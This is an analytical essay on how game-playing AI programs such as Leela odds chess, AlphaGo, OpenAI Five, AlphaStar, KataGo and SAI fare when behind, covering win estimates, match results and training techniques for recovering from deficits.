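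The most useful figure may be the rating at which a human scores 50% against Leela. These are rough estimates, mostly Kaufman's or taken from Leela's performance ratings:

| Leela's handicap | Classical games | Blitz games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knight | 2600 | Above any human |
| Rook | 2400 | About 2900 |
| Two knights | 2000 | – |
| Queen, with the opponent missing a knight | – | About 2580 |
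| Queen | – | Near 2400 |

The classical estimate for two knights allows for a surprisingly poor result in Jerusalem, where Leela won one game, drew three and lost one. A computer crash caused one of the draws, and three of the five games were against players aged 12 or 13 who were probably stronger than their ratings.

LeelaPieceOdds, the program for larger handicaps, grades them more finely, from two missing knights to a missing queen and both rooks. The Lc0 project estimated that each extra point of missing material lowers the program's strength by about 70 rating points. If so, a large setback is not much worse than a medium one. The drop looks far steeper in classical games, since the table has a gap of 600 rating points between one missing knight and two.

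Training also affects how well Leela recovers from a given loss of material. By Kaufman's values, two rooks are worth the same as a queen, but Leela does much better without its queen than without both rooks, because it has a network specially trained for queen odds. According to Kaufman in *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded*, a new network raised the program's strength at handicaps such as two knights or two rooks by about 100 points on average in tests against programs that imitate humans.

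### Thinking time, draws and human error

Apart from the handicap, thinking time affects the results most. At rook odds, Leela's performance rating was 2909 in blitz against top-50 players and 2321 in the classical games in Jerusalem, a gap of almost 600 points. By the usual estimates, extra time improves human play by about 500 points in games without odds, so the Leela Chess Zero project concludes that time matters even more in odds games.

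I would not put much weight on the exact figure, though.

The blitz opponents had an average rating of 2714, while the classical opponents averaged 2166. Even within Jerusalem, Leela performed about 200 points better against titled players than against the rest, so some of the 600 points may come from the opponents rather than the time control. The match with Liang is a cleaner comparison because the opponent stayed the same. All six of Leela's wins came in the ten games at 3+2, and in the other four Liang won once and drew three times. In one-minute games against players with Lichess ratings above 3000, Leela's queen-odds version won 338, drew 50 and lost 58.

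Many of these results therefore show recovery against people who have little time to think. In *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026), the chess programmer Chris Whittington objected to the queen-for-knight event on these grounds. He argued that blitz proves nothing because it is too easy to overlook something, and asked for games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman answered that strong players rarely agree to long games for small prizes, and that cheating is harder to detect in long games. The Jerusalem games meet most of Whittington's objection, and Leela still scored 71% there, although against much weaker players than the grandmasters it beat at blitz.

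Online games also have less at stake. Most of the million or so games were casual, and a few people played a large number of them. One International Master lost 169 of 177 games in two weeks, a record that reflects the player more than the handicap. Nakamura talked to an audience throughout the knight-odds match and had planned to play only three games. Kaufman and the other developers also report most of the results themselves, though anyone can look up the games on Lichess.

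Draws need separate treatment, because a draw saves a lost game without bringing the program back to a position where it is likely to win. When Leela is still far behind, it often allows a draw by repetition, in which the same position occurs three times. This is sensible for a program that is a rook down, but it also gives opponents an easy way to avoid losing. Pablo Restrepo, an amateur, drew five of 14 blitz games at rook odds. In one, Restrepo locked the pawns together and spent most of 125 moves shifting the king between two squares, and Leela never broke through.

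The Leela Chess Zero project suggests that the engine did worse against lower-rated players because they accept draws by repetition where stronger players play on. The Jerusalem results don't support this, since untitled players drew three of their 14 rook-odds games and titled players drew five of 17. A more likely explanation is that many of the players were young and better than their ratings.

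Everyone who beat Leela at rook odds in Jerusalem had an accuracy of at least 97% on Lichess's measure, which compares a player's moves with Stockfish's choices. Some players lost with 90–92%. Part of this gap is inevitable, because accuracy falls when a move reduces the player's chance of winning, and nobody can lose a won game without making such moves. But the losing scores show that playing well most of the time was not enough, even with an extra rook and hours to think.

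The errors that let Leela recover depend on the handicap. At rook odds, Leela typically reduces the deficit gradually until one serious error by the human makes the game close, then wins through the human's further small errors. At full queen odds, Leela relies more on a single trap, and Kaufman says the human usually, but not always, has to make at least one fairly obvious blunder.

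## What happened when Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft II programs fell behind

In most of the games described here, the program got into trouble during play, whereas in odds chess it starts at a disadvantage. For several of these games, the developers published the program's win estimate, so we can compare when something went wrong with when the estimate fell.

### AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee Sedol

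Lee Sedol had already lost the match to AlphaGo, three games to none, when game 4 began on 13 March 2016. AlphaGo played Black and held a strong position for the first half of the game. Commentators called Lee's move 78, in the middle of the board, brilliant. Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* that AlphaGo's reply at move 79 was a mistake. AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves.

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote on Twitter that AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning was about 70% at move 79 and "dived on move 87", as quoted in NPR's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016). AlphaGo played Black, which makes the odd-numbered moves, so it had made four moves, from 79 to 85, by the time the estimate fell. During those moves it was still winning by its own estimate, so it had no reason to change course.

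AlphaGo played 46 more moves after the drop and never recovered. A reporter from The Verge, whose account appears in Inverse's *Why Lee Sedol Finally Beat Google's AlphaGo at Go*, thought some of its moves looked more like mistakes than strategies. Programs that choose whichever move has the best chance of winning commonly play badly when behind, since they have little basis for choosing once every move seems to lose.

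Lee's move may not deserve the credit for his win. Michael Redmond, a top professional who was commentating in English, said on the day that it was brilliant and had enabled Lee to win. But *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that after a careful review Redmond was convinced the move "didn't actually work". If so, an estimate of 70% was reasonable just before move 79 and badly wrong just after it. A later review using KataGo, AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), also supports this view, reporting that KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead. So the move that led to AlphaGo's loss would hardly have been a setback for a stronger program in the same position.

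DeepMind put the chance that a human would play move 78 at 1 in 10,000, according to a statement reproduced by History of Information. A tree search that spends most of its visits on likely moves would barely have examined such a move. That may be why AlphaGo was unprepared for it, but it doesn't explain why AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning was still high several moves later. Hassabis said at the time that the team did not yet know what had happened. *Lee scores first victory against AlphaGo* (Janjevic, 2016) reports that Lee claimed to have found weaknesses in the program.

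Two days later, in game 5, the same thing seemed to be happening again. AlphaGo, now playing White, made a move at 48 that Redmond compared to the mistake in game 4. Ten moves later it made an exchange that killed one of its own groups. In *Challenge Match*, DeepMind's commentary on the game, the professional player Fan Hui asks whether this was another critical blunder. He studied the program's data and found that its estimated chance of winning had barely changed. The dead stones still had some value because they made possible a large move at the bottom of the board that would have failed earlier. AlphaGo played it at once. Its estimate rose from 56% at move 26 to above 70% by move 68 and 92% at move 144. Lee resigned after 280 moves.

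If those estimates were right, AlphaGo was never behind in game 5, though the commentators kept changing their minds about who was ahead until near the end. Lee also helped AlphaGo by playing a cautious move at 79, which Fan thinks Lee may have regretted more than any other move in the match. AlphaGo's own analysis rated a bolder move higher, and the outcome would have remained uncertain after it.

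A steady estimate can therefore mean that nothing is wrong, as it probably did in game 5, or that the program has not detected a problem. The two cases look the same during the game. Using sharp falls in the estimate to identify setbacks would also date the one in game 4 eight moves too late.

### OpenAI Five before it beat the champions

OpenAI Five made its estimate from the first moment of each game. At that point the main thing that varies is which heroes each team has, so the estimate mainly reflects how the two line-ups compare. OpenAI used this to choose heroes, calculating the estimate for each of 11 million possible match-ups. The table lists the estimates from OpenAI Five's best-known matches at the start of each game, after both sides had chosen their heroes.

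| Date | Opponent | Estimate at the start | Length | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 August 2018 | Benchmark team, game 1 | 95% | 22 minutes | Won |
| 5 August 2018 | Benchmark team, game 2 | 76% | 25 minutes | Won |
| 5 August 2018 | Benchmark team, game 3 | 2.9% | 36 minutes | Lost |
| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming | – | 51 minutes | Lost |
| 23 August 2018 | Chinese star players | – | 45 minutes | Lost |
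| 13 April 2019 | OG, game 1 | Above 65% | Under 40 minutes | Won |

The benchmark opponents ranked in the top 0.05% of players, and four of the five had played professionally. For the third game, the organisers let the audience choose OpenAI Five's heroes, and the audience deliberately chose badly. This is the closest Dota 2 comes to odds chess. The program's estimated chance of winning started at 2.9% and rose as high as 17%, but it lost (OpenAI, 2018).

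The program's estimated chance of winning rose from 2.9% to 17%. If the estimates were accurate, the program would win 2.9% of all games from that starting point and 17% of those in which it reached 17%, so it could reach 17% in at most about one game in six. That makes this partial comeback a little unusual, but not remarkable. Human opponents might also have been easier to come back against than copies of the program, which are the opponents its estimates are based on, but one game isn't enough to tell.

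The two losses at The International, the game's world championship, were different because neither began with a hopeless line-up. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), the program kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. In the first, paiN Gaming, one of the world's top 18 teams, started strongly. OpenAI Five regained some ground in the middle of the game but then lost to a series of well-planned attacks. The second game, against a team of Chinese stars, went back and forth before the program lost.

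Several changes OpenAI had made since the benchmark could explain this. The opponents were much stronger, and a third party had chosen the heroes. The rules for couriers, which carry items from the shop to the heroes, had also changed. In the benchmark, every hero had its own courier that could not be killed, and the constant supply of healing items let the program's heroes keep attacking when they would normally have had to retreat. At The International, each team had a single courier that the enemy could kill. OpenAI Five had started training under this rule less than a week earlier.

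OpenAI did not believe that the courier change caused the losses. The Wire, however, describes heroes that constantly played as though they could get items wherever they were. If that is right, part of the program's style was brittle, since it depended on a supply of items that the new rules had cut off. The Wire also describes heroes that were reluctant to split up even when they didn't need to stay together, and that sometimes used powerful spells on opponents too weak to be worth it. On several occasions, human observers could quickly see a better course of action. These observations don't separate the effect of the rule change from that of better opponents, but they suggest that the program had trouble with more than fighting.

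### A setback against OG

The first game against OG is the clearest example of a recovery. About five minutes in, OG killed three of OpenAI Five's heroes in quick succession, and the program's win estimate dropped. At about 18 minutes, OpenAI Five killed three of OG's heroes in a row, gathered its own heroes in the middle of the map and advanced. Its win estimate was then 95%, and it won the game.

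Berner and colleagues write that the early deaths cast doubt on the program's lead, and that the events at 18 minutes turned a good position into a great one. So OpenAI Five had lost only part of an advantage, which is much easier to recover from than falling to 2.9%. Dead heroes also return to the game after a delay. OG gained gold and time from the kills, but OpenAI Five still had many minutes to make up the difference.

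The estimate responded much faster than AlphaGo's had against Lee. This may be partly because the program's input directly shows that three heroes are dead, whereas the damage from a bad Go move may not become visible until many moves later. A program could therefore be good at detecting sudden losses but slow to detect that its position is gradually getting worse.

The researchers later trained a second program, Rerun, from scratch and used successive versions of it to estimate each side's chances throughout the game against OG. With more training, its estimates converged on those of OpenAI Five. The drop at five minutes was therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one network, although two programs trained in the same way could make the same errors.

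By the time it played OG, OpenAI Five tended to avoid fights and gather resources when it was behind, which its early versions had not learned to do. The match was also limited to 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and the rules excluded items that let a player control several units at once. These limits ruled out many strategies that a champion team might have used to put the program in trouble.

### The Arena and the team that won ten in a row

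OpenAI Five's four-day public trial, called Arena, began five days after the match with OG. Leaving out the games that people abandoned, the program won 4,075 and lost 42. It lost to 29 of the 3,193 teams that played.

Humans first beat OpenAI Five after 459 games, more than six hours into the event, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, won that game in 45 minutes. The 115 players on winning teams had an average rating of 6,500, and 63% of them held Immortal rank, the highest in the game. Even so, teams that beat OpenAI Five at least once won only 24% of their games against it.

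One team did far better, winning ten games in a row. A team with an even chance of winning each game would do that about once in 1,000 attempts, so this team had probably found a method that worked most of the time. ONE Esports describes how the team played.

In Dota 2, computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march along three lanes towards each base. The human team split-pushed, which means advancing along a lane while avoiding battles with the whole enemy team. It also intercepted the program's creeps before they reached the humans' base. Buildings are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby, so OpenAI Five's heroes could not break through even when they reached the base. The human players used invisibility, which the program handled poorly, to escape ambushes and to attack buildings before running away. They also bought items that do extra damage to buildings. Once the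 Ancient, the building that decides the game, was exposed, they could destroy it before the program reacted.

This plan avoided the large group battles on which OpenAI Five relied heavily. A team can lose most of its fights and still win by destroying the Ancient, so an opponent that keeps avoiding battle can make an advantage in fighting almost useless. OpenAI Five was also slow to defend its Ancient, so it could go from a playable position to a lost game with little time to recover.

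Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against bots programmed by hand. The ten-game streak doesn't contradict him, because the winning team's method took coordination and skill. But the 99% win rate is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the event ended after four days, while players were still using Reddit and Discord to share the weaknesses they found. With more time, more teams might have learned the winning team's method.

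Further training might also have removed some of the weaknesses. Brockman thought the program could learn to deal with invisibility, but called its scripted parts "a clear weakness that won't change with training". Those parts were hand-written rules for things such as controlling the courier and choosing the order in which heroes bought items. If a team exploits one of those rules, the program can adapt only through the decisions its network makes.

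### AlphaStar against MaNa

AlphaStar won its first ten games against professionals, in December 2018. It beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0, then trained for another week and beat MaNa 5–0. All the games took place on one map, and both sides played Protoss, the only one of the game's three races that AlphaStar had learned. TLO normally played a different race.

Ten wins without a loss still leave a good deal of uncertainty about a program's true win rate. A program that wins only 74% of its games has about a 5% chance of winning ten in a row. DeepMind also used a different agent, with its own style, in each of the ten games. This made it harder for the professionals to use what they had learned, because a flaw MaNa spotted in one agent might not be in the next.

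How AlphaStar won is also disputed. DeepMind credited better decisions about strategy and the control of units, and pointed out that AlphaStar issued fewer commands per minute on average than either professional. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, looked instead at the busiest five seconds of fighting. In games between human professionals, players usually peaked at 200 to 350 commands per minute during combat. In each of its five wins over MaNa, AlphaStar reached nearly 500 or more, with perfect accuracy. Many of MaNa's fastest actions, by contrast, were repeated key presses early in the game that had little effect.

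Korzekwa notes that a player with a smaller army can often win a battle by controlling each unit better, so AlphaStar could have used its speed to make up for earlier mistakes. Such comebacks would show an advantage in carrying out orders, but would be little evidence that the program could find a new plan when an old one failed. AlphaStar also saw every visible unit on the map at once, while its opponents had to move a camera to see different areas.

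The exhibition game on 24 January 2019 removed part of that advantage. MaNa played a new AlphaStar prototype that had to move a camera like a human player and had trained for only seven days, half as long as the agents in the earlier match. MaNa repeatedly raided AlphaStar's base with a small force. AlphaStar kept pulling its army back to deal with the raids, which gave MaNa time to build an army that won the game.

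Each raid was probably a small setback, but the damage added up because AlphaStar made the same poor response every time. MaNa could learn from every raid, but AlphaStar's network had stopped training before the game began. In the retry model, AlphaStar had plenty of further attempts but gained little from them because it did not change its approach.

Korzekwa considers three explanations for the loss. The prototype may have struggled with the camera, it may have had too little training, or AlphaStar may have had such flaws all along and MaNa didn't find one until the sixth game. Korzekwa thinks the first two are the main causes. The prototype seemed worse than the earlier agents at handling events on opposite sides of the map and less willing to divide its forces, as one would expect of a player that can't easily look at two places at once.

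The score of the earlier match is weak evidence against the third explanation, because no agent in that match played MaNa twice. DeepMind's internal ratings also showed little sign of a weakness. They put the camera version almost level with the version that saw the whole map, and well above both professionals. But those ratings came from games between agents in AlphaStar's own league, where a flaw doesn't lower an agent's rating unless another agent exploits it. DeepMind had noted that professionals used to beat StarCraft programs easily by finding inventive ways to provoke mistakes, and it hoped that training in a league would produce more reliable play.

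AlphaStar later played anonymously on the public European ranked ladder, so most opponents did not know they were facing a program. This was a fairer test of general skill but a poor way to find exploitable habits, because few people had a reason to look for them or a chance to play the same agent again.

### Comebacks that nobody counted

Programs clearly got into trouble in six of the games above and won only one of them, the first game against OG. That is a recovery rate of 17%, but from a very biased sample. Every loss includes a setback, or at least a bad starting position, and people study the losses of famous programs closely. A win after a setback gets much less attention, and may go unnoticed unless someone checks how the win estimate changed during the game.

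OpenAI Five lost 42 of the completed Arena games, but its comeback rate depends on how many games it fell clearly behind in, and that number is missing. If it fell behind in 50 games, it came back to win 16% of them. If it fell behind in 100, it won 58% of them, and if it fell behind in 1,000, about 96%. Estimating the rate would require going through the games and counting those in which its estimated chance of winning fell below some fixed level, such as 20%. Even that count would miss any setbacks that the estimate didn't reflect.

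Human opponents may have been too weak to put these programs in trouble very often, but a stronger program could do so much more reliably. Rerun, the second Dota 2 program, eventually won more than 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five. OpenAI Five must have fallen behind in almost all of those games, and it hardly ever recovered. Whatever ability it had to come back against humans did not carry over to an opponent that made fewer mistakes.

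A new match between a program and top professionals in a real-time game could provide better evidence, particularly if the developers published the win estimates. In November 2025, Elon Musk proposed that Grok 5, a planned model from his company xAI, play the best human team in 2026 at League of Legends, a game similar to Dota 2. Sheep Esports reports that T1, the reigning world champions, accepted.

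The terms proposed for Grok 5's match against a top League of Legends team would remove several advantages that complicate the older results. According to VnExpress' *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok*, Grok 5 would see the game only through a camera pointed at the monitor, and its reaction time and clicking speed could not exceed human levels. Musk also said it would be able to play any game by reading the instructions and experimenting. If so, it might have less practice at League of Legends than OpenAI Five had at Dota 2, and would have to rely more on working out what to do when something went wrong. But the match had not taken place by 11 November 2026, when Grok 5 was still a future model, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026).

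## How programs learn, or fail to learn, to play from behind

In its one loss to Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played poorly once it had fallen behind. Programs like this get better at what they are rewarded for, in the kinds of positions that come up in training. Most Go programs were rewarded for winning, regardless of the margin, and self-play between equals rarely gave them much practice at catching up. Developers have since changed both the reward and the self-play, and some have measured how much the changes helped.

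### Why a losing program plays badly

Most strong Go programs pick the move with the highest estimated chance of winning and ignore the final margin. This matches the rules of Go and works well in close games. But programs of this type handle very good and very bad positions poorly, a known weakness according to Wu, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go*. Some made-up estimates show why:

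| Position | Move | Estimated chance of winning | Expected final margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Far behind | Solid defence | 1.0% | 12 points behind |
| Far behind | Hopeless invasion | 1.1% | 40 points behind |
| Level | Good move | 52% | 1 point ahead |
| Level | Careless move | 38% | 4 points behind |
| Far ahead | Good move | 99.2% | 25 points ahead |
| Far ahead | Slack move | 99.3% | 8 points ahead |

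In the level position, five points raise the estimated chance of winning by 14 percentage points, so the program has a clear reason to choose the good move. When it is far behind, it plays the invasion because the estimate for that move is a tenth of a percentage point higher. No estimate is that accurate, so the choice is close to random. The estimates are also based on an opponent as strong as the program. A weaker player might well give back 12 points but is unlikely to give back 40, so the solid defence is much better against that player.

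The slack move in the last row gives up 17 points, which does no harm if the estimates are right. But if the program has overlooked something, the mistake is more likely to erase a lead of 8 points than a lead of 25.

Maximising the average margin instead would cause a different problem, because it can favour bad gambles. Suppose one move wins by half a point for certain, and another wins by 100 points one time in ten and otherwise loses by 5. The second move has the better average margin, 5.5 points, but loses 90% of the time. *SAI* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2018) gives this kind of gamble as the reason why programs that maximise the score play worse. Developers have therefore looked for ways to keep the chance of winning as the goal while making it more sensitive to points.

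### Pretending that the game is close

With dynamic komi, a program chooses its moves as if komi, White's bonus for moving second, were larger or smaller than it is. If White is 20 points behind, adding 20 imaginary points makes the position look even, so any move that loses more ground clearly lowers the program's estimated chance of winning. White then tries to stay within 20 points, which keeps the game close enough for the opponent's mistakes to matter.

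Wu and colleagues trained a network that estimates the chance of winning at 41 different values of komi. Their method finds the komi closest to the real one that brings the estimate to between 45% and 55%. The program applies about 97% of the difference between the two komi values at the start of the game, half by move 162 and about 13% by move 250, so near the end it is again playing for a real win.

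They tested the method in their program, CGI, which played White against an older version of itself. In handicap games, the older version received up to four stones, each worth about seven points. Each percentage below comes from 250 games, and the last column gives the improvement in Elo points, calculated with the usual formula.

| Handicap | Wins without dynamic komi | Wins with dynamic komi | Gain in Elo |
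| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80.8% | 83.2% | 28 |
| 1 stone | 74.0% | 80.0% | 59 |
| 2 stones | 50.0% | 57.2% | 50 |
| 3 stones | 30.4% | 41.6% | 85 |
| 4 stones | 10.8% | 18.4% | 108 |

The gain in even games is well within the margin of error, and the gains at one and two stones could also be chance, but those at three and four stones probably are not. An older method, which shifts komi by the expected score, did no better than ordinary play in even games but won 22.0% of the four-stone games, about twice as many as CGI won without dynamic komi. So a change can make a program much better at catching up while leaving its strength in even games about the same.

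However, with a third method that changed komi by only one point at a time, CGI won 9.2% of the games in which it gave four stones, slightly fewer than with no adjustment. The tests used one second per move and an opponent closely related to CGI. Even with the best method, CGI lost almost four in five of the four-stone games.

### When pretending makes things worse

The Go program SAI, whose name stands for Sensible Artificial Intelligence, uses a formula for how the chance of winning depends on points:

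chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(*α* + *x*)))

Here *α* is the player's expected lead, *x* is a number of imaginary bonus points, and *β* is larger when the result is more settled. If *β* is 0.2, going from 5 points behind to 5 points ahead raises the chance of winning from 27% to 73%. The same ten-point gain from 30 points behind to 20 behind raises it only from 0.2% to 1.8%.

SAI can average its chance of winning over a range of imaginary bonuses, from zero up to one that would make the game closer. At a moderate setting, a player with a 2% chance of winning considers every bonus up to the one that would raise that chance to 26%. At the full setting, the range extends to the bonus that would make the game even.

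In a second paper, *SAI*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) tried this on a small 9-by-9 board. Three strong networks played White against a much weaker one, which began with two stones already on the board. That is a huge advantage on such a small board, so in one version White received 6.5 points in return. Two of the strong networks won less than 5% of these games with the ordinary objective, but 12.0% and 22.5% with the moderate setting. The third had done better with the ordinary objective and did not improve. The full setting brought no further gain, and results with smaller handicaps were inconsistent.

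Against an equal opponent, the same idea lowered the win rate. The strong networks won 30.0% of their games as Black against themselves, since the usual komi slightly favours White on this board. With the full setting, they won only 11.5%. When the researchers turned it on only while the program was ahead, they won 29.3%, so nearly all of the drop came from using it while behind. Morandin and colleagues had expected this, because the setting gives the program a "delusional overestimate of its chances of victory".

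The best way to play from behind depends on the opponent. A player who trails a weaker opponent can stay close and wait for errors, while one who trails an equal may have to gamble early, before the position is beyond saving. A desperate move may therefore be right against an equal but waste points against a weaker opponent, and a program trained only on games between equals cannot tell the two situations apart. The Leela odds programs address this by giving the search an estimate of how much weaker the opponent is.

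Moderate deficits may not need any of these remedies, because a program that puts its chance of winning at around 34% can still distinguish good moves from bad ones. SAI also played five games against Oh Chimin, an amateur of about professional strength, using the ordinary objective. Whenever SAI won, it gave Oh two more points in the next game. In the third game SAI gave four points and was behind by its own estimate, but Oh missed a winning sequence at move 30, and SAI won. Oh repeated the same opening in the fourth game, with six points, and won. In the fifth, SAI again gave six points, and it estimated its chance of winning at 33.8% until Oh made a mistake at move 26. The estimate then rose to 64.7%, and SAI won by a point and a half.

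Slack play by a leader also seems to do less harm than one might expect. Leela Zero, a strong program that ignores the margin, won all 200 of its games against the weak network, while SAI, set to aim for large margins, won 194. Two strong amateurs then examined 20 wins by each program without knowing which was which. They found no inferior moves by the winner in 18 of SAI's games, compared with 11 of Leela Zero's. SAI's average margin was 16.0 points, and Leela Zero's was 6.3.

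### KataGo's bonus for points

KataGo handles the problem by adding a small bonus for points to the value of winning. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, counts a win as 1 and a loss as −1, then adds

0.4 × (2/*π*) × arctan((*x* − *x*₀)/19)

for a game on the full board, where *x* is the final margin and *x*₀ is the margin KataGo expects when it starts its search. Finishing ten points above expectation is worth about as much as an extra 6 percentage points of winning chance. Finishing 100 points above it is worth only about 18. A losing KataGo therefore still has a reason to prefer losing by 10 points to losing by 20, but little reason to chase an enormous and unlikely gain.

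Wu added the bonus partly to improve handicap play. The paper tests several other techniques by training KataGo without them, but it does not test the bonus this way, so it does not show how much the bonus helps KataGo recover.

Most of a Go network works on small neighbourhoods of the board, and no single neighbourhood shows who is ahead. KataGo's network has extra layers that combine information from the whole board. Wu points out that strong players of many games prefer simple moves when winning and complications when losing, and that these layers make it possible for a network to do the same. Without them, KataGo needed about 1.6 times as much training to reach the same strength. But this result measures overall strength, and the gain may have come entirely from using the whole-board information in other ways.

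### Practice in bad positions

A better objective is of limited use if the program has hardly ever seen the position in front of it. Two equal players who start level and play well spend much of their time in fairly balanced games. Many programs also resign once their chances are very low, which removes the rest of a lost game from the training data. Wu gave KataGo several kinds of unusual practice, partly so that it could analyse amateur games, which contain mistakes that would never occur in its own:

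| Kind of practice | Share of training | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unusual komi | 5% of games | Komi typically varies by about 10 points instead of 1 |
| Handicap games | 5% of games | Black receives up to three extra moves on the full board |
| Strange openings | 5% of games | KataGo plays the best of 3 to 10 random moves, then continues |
| Alternative moves | 2.5% of positions | KataGo tries a different move, often a poor one, and learns how to answer it |

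KataGo generates all of these positions itself by choosing some moves partly or wholly at random. Because none of them come from human games, they may not include mistakes that people make for reasons of their own.

The handicap games also provide less practice at being behind than their share suggests. In 90% of them, KataGo adjusts komi to make up for Black's extra moves, so White faces an unusual board but has a fair chance of winning. The extra moves put White at a real disadvantage in only about one in 200 of all games, or roughly 21,000 of the 4.2 million in the original training run. Unusual komi provides more practice, leaving one side at least ten points worse off than usual in about 1.6% of all games.

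KataGo does not resign during training, so it plays lost games to the end. But once the losing side's chance of winning has stayed below 5% for five turns, KataGo searches less and keeps fewer of the positions for training, down to one in ten when the chance is close to zero. This saves time but gives KataGo less of the practice that a player with a very large handicap would need.

SAI's training has a similar gap. One game in three starts from an intermediate position of an earlier game, with komi reset so that both sides have equal chances. This teaches SAI to judge lopsided boards, but not to play when it is losing. Wu expected KataGo's unusual games to have little effect on its overall strength and did not measure their effect on comebacks. Both programs also practice against copies of themselves, which make few errors for the losing side to exploit. The Leela odds networks get more relevant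 practice because they train against an opponent that imitates humans.

OpenAI Five also practised from uneven positions. Berner and colleagues chose both teams' heroes at random and varied each hero's starting level, gold, armour and speed, so one side often began with an advantage. They did not report whether this made the program better at comebacks.

### How OpenAI Five learned to wait

OpenAI Five changed how it handled a deficit as it trained. Early on, according to Berner and colleagues, it played for large group fights instead of building up resources. It often won in under 20 minutes if it got an early advantage. If the other team avoided those fights, OpenAI Five fell far behind and could not recover, and these losses often took more than 45 minutes. The strategy was brittle because it worked only against opponents who agreed to fight.

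Later versions still relied on group fights but gave more of their gold to their strongest heroes. When behind, they avoided fights and gathered resources.

One likely cause is that its opponents improved. Once copies of the program had learned to avoid early fights, a team that depended on those fights would lose, and training would weaken the habit. OpenAI Five also played some games against older versions of itself, more often the ones it could not yet beat reliably.

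OpenAI Five's reward may also have helped it learn to play from behind. The program was rewarded for collecting resources and penalized for losing heroes, as well as being rewarded for winning. A team with almost no chance of winning could therefore still learn that gathering gold was better than dying in another fight. In Go, dynamic komi addresses much the same problem by adjusting the score needed to win, so that a program that is far behind can still tell better moves from worse ones.

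Such a reward can also fail to reflect an improvement. One team member found that setting 128 of the network's values to zero made it win about 55% of games against the unchanged version. The rewards were about the same with and without the change, which is probably why training had never produced it.

The benefits of waiting come later, so a program also has to connect a decision with results several minutes away. The researchers took a skilled version that gave most weight to rewards within about three minutes and continued its training with longer horizons. Its win rate rose, and the longest horizons they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, worked best. However, they didn't measure wins from behind separately.

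None of this establishes why the program's style changed. The description comes from human players' comments, and Berner and colleagues warn that the style is hard to analyse rigorously. The description is still useful evidence, because the early versions had the same basic design but could not play from behind until they had more training, and perhaps better opponents.

### The AlphaStar league

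AlphaStar went through a similar change. It replaced its early rushes, such as building gun turrets beside the enemy's base before the base had any defences, with other plans. DeepMind reports that one of these was to build more workers than usual to strengthen the economy.

Ordinary self-play was not enough for StarCraft II, because agents kept forgetting how to beat strategies they no longer faced. Playing against a mixture of all past versions did not produce strong agents either. DeepMind compares its solution to practising with friends whose goal is to expose a player's flaws rather than to beat everyone.

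Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe the 2019 version of AlphaStar in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Its league had three kinds of agent and saved copies of them during training, which produced almost 900 players in 44 days.

| Agent | Number | Opponents | Starts again? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main agents | 3 | Each other and past players, especially those that beat them | Never |
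| Main exploiters | 3 | The main agents | After each saved copy |
| League exploiters | 6 | All past players | After one saved copy in four, on average |

The league saves a copy of an exploiter when it beats all its targets in more than 70% of games, or when a time limit runs out. An exploiter that is reset to a network that imitates human players may find a different weakness next time.

Exploiters do not have to play well in general. A reckless attack is enough if the main agents can't stop it, so the league deliberately produces brittle strategies and uses them as training partners. About 3 million sets of three agents with at least one exploiter beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Only about 200 sets made up entirely of main agents did so.

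AlphaStar gives its main agents more games against the past players that beat them more often, so they keep meeting the attacks that beat them. If an opponent's weight is the square of its win rate, a player that beats the main agent 90% of the time gets 8,100 times as many games as one that wins 1% of the time. If main agents played all 900 past players equally often, a single dangerous one would appear in about 0.1% of games, and an agent could ignore it and lose very few extra games.

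The researchers tested the exploiters' value in a smaller experiment with one map and one race:

| Agents in the league | Rating of the main agents | Result of the whole population against others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With both kinds of exploiter | 1824 | 62% |

In the last column, each population plays its best mixture of agents, so a low figure means the population is easy to exploit. Exploiters improved the ratings, but they changed exploitability much more.

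A related test showed that agents with similar ratings can differ widely in how well they play against their own past versions. Plain self-play produced agents rated 1519, almost as high as the 1540 for main agents that also practised against past players. But the plain self-play agents had an average win rate of 46% against the past version of themselves that was hardest to beat, compared with about 70% for the main agents.

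In the full league, the exploiters became less successful over time, and the main agents improved against 17 test strategies that were not part of their training. Vinyals and colleagues take both as signs that the main agents were becoming more robust.

### Weaknesses that nobody in training attacks

When it announced AlphaStar in January 2019, DeepMind wrote that the league finds the approaches that are "most reliable and least likely to go wrong". On the same day, MaNa used repeated raids to beat the prototype that used a camera. That prototype came from an earlier version of the league and had trained for only a week, so the loss is weak evidence about the final system. But it does show that DeepMind's claim has limits, because competition removes a brittle strategy only if some opponent in training learns to exploit it. Otherwise, training reinforces the strategy.

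Early rushes are probably among the easiest brittle lines of play to remove, because they happen in many games, a successful defence leads quickly to a win, and human players already know how to defend against them. A weakness that takes a long and unusual series of moves to exploit is much harder to find by trial and error.

The search also depended heavily on human play. All of AlphaStar's agents began by imitating people, and training penalised them for moving too far from human habits. In the smaller experiment, agents trained without human data reached a rating of just 149. Exploiters that start from human play are good at finding weaknesses near the strategies people use, which is useful preparation for human opponents, but they are less likely to find a weakness that only a very strange opponent would attack.

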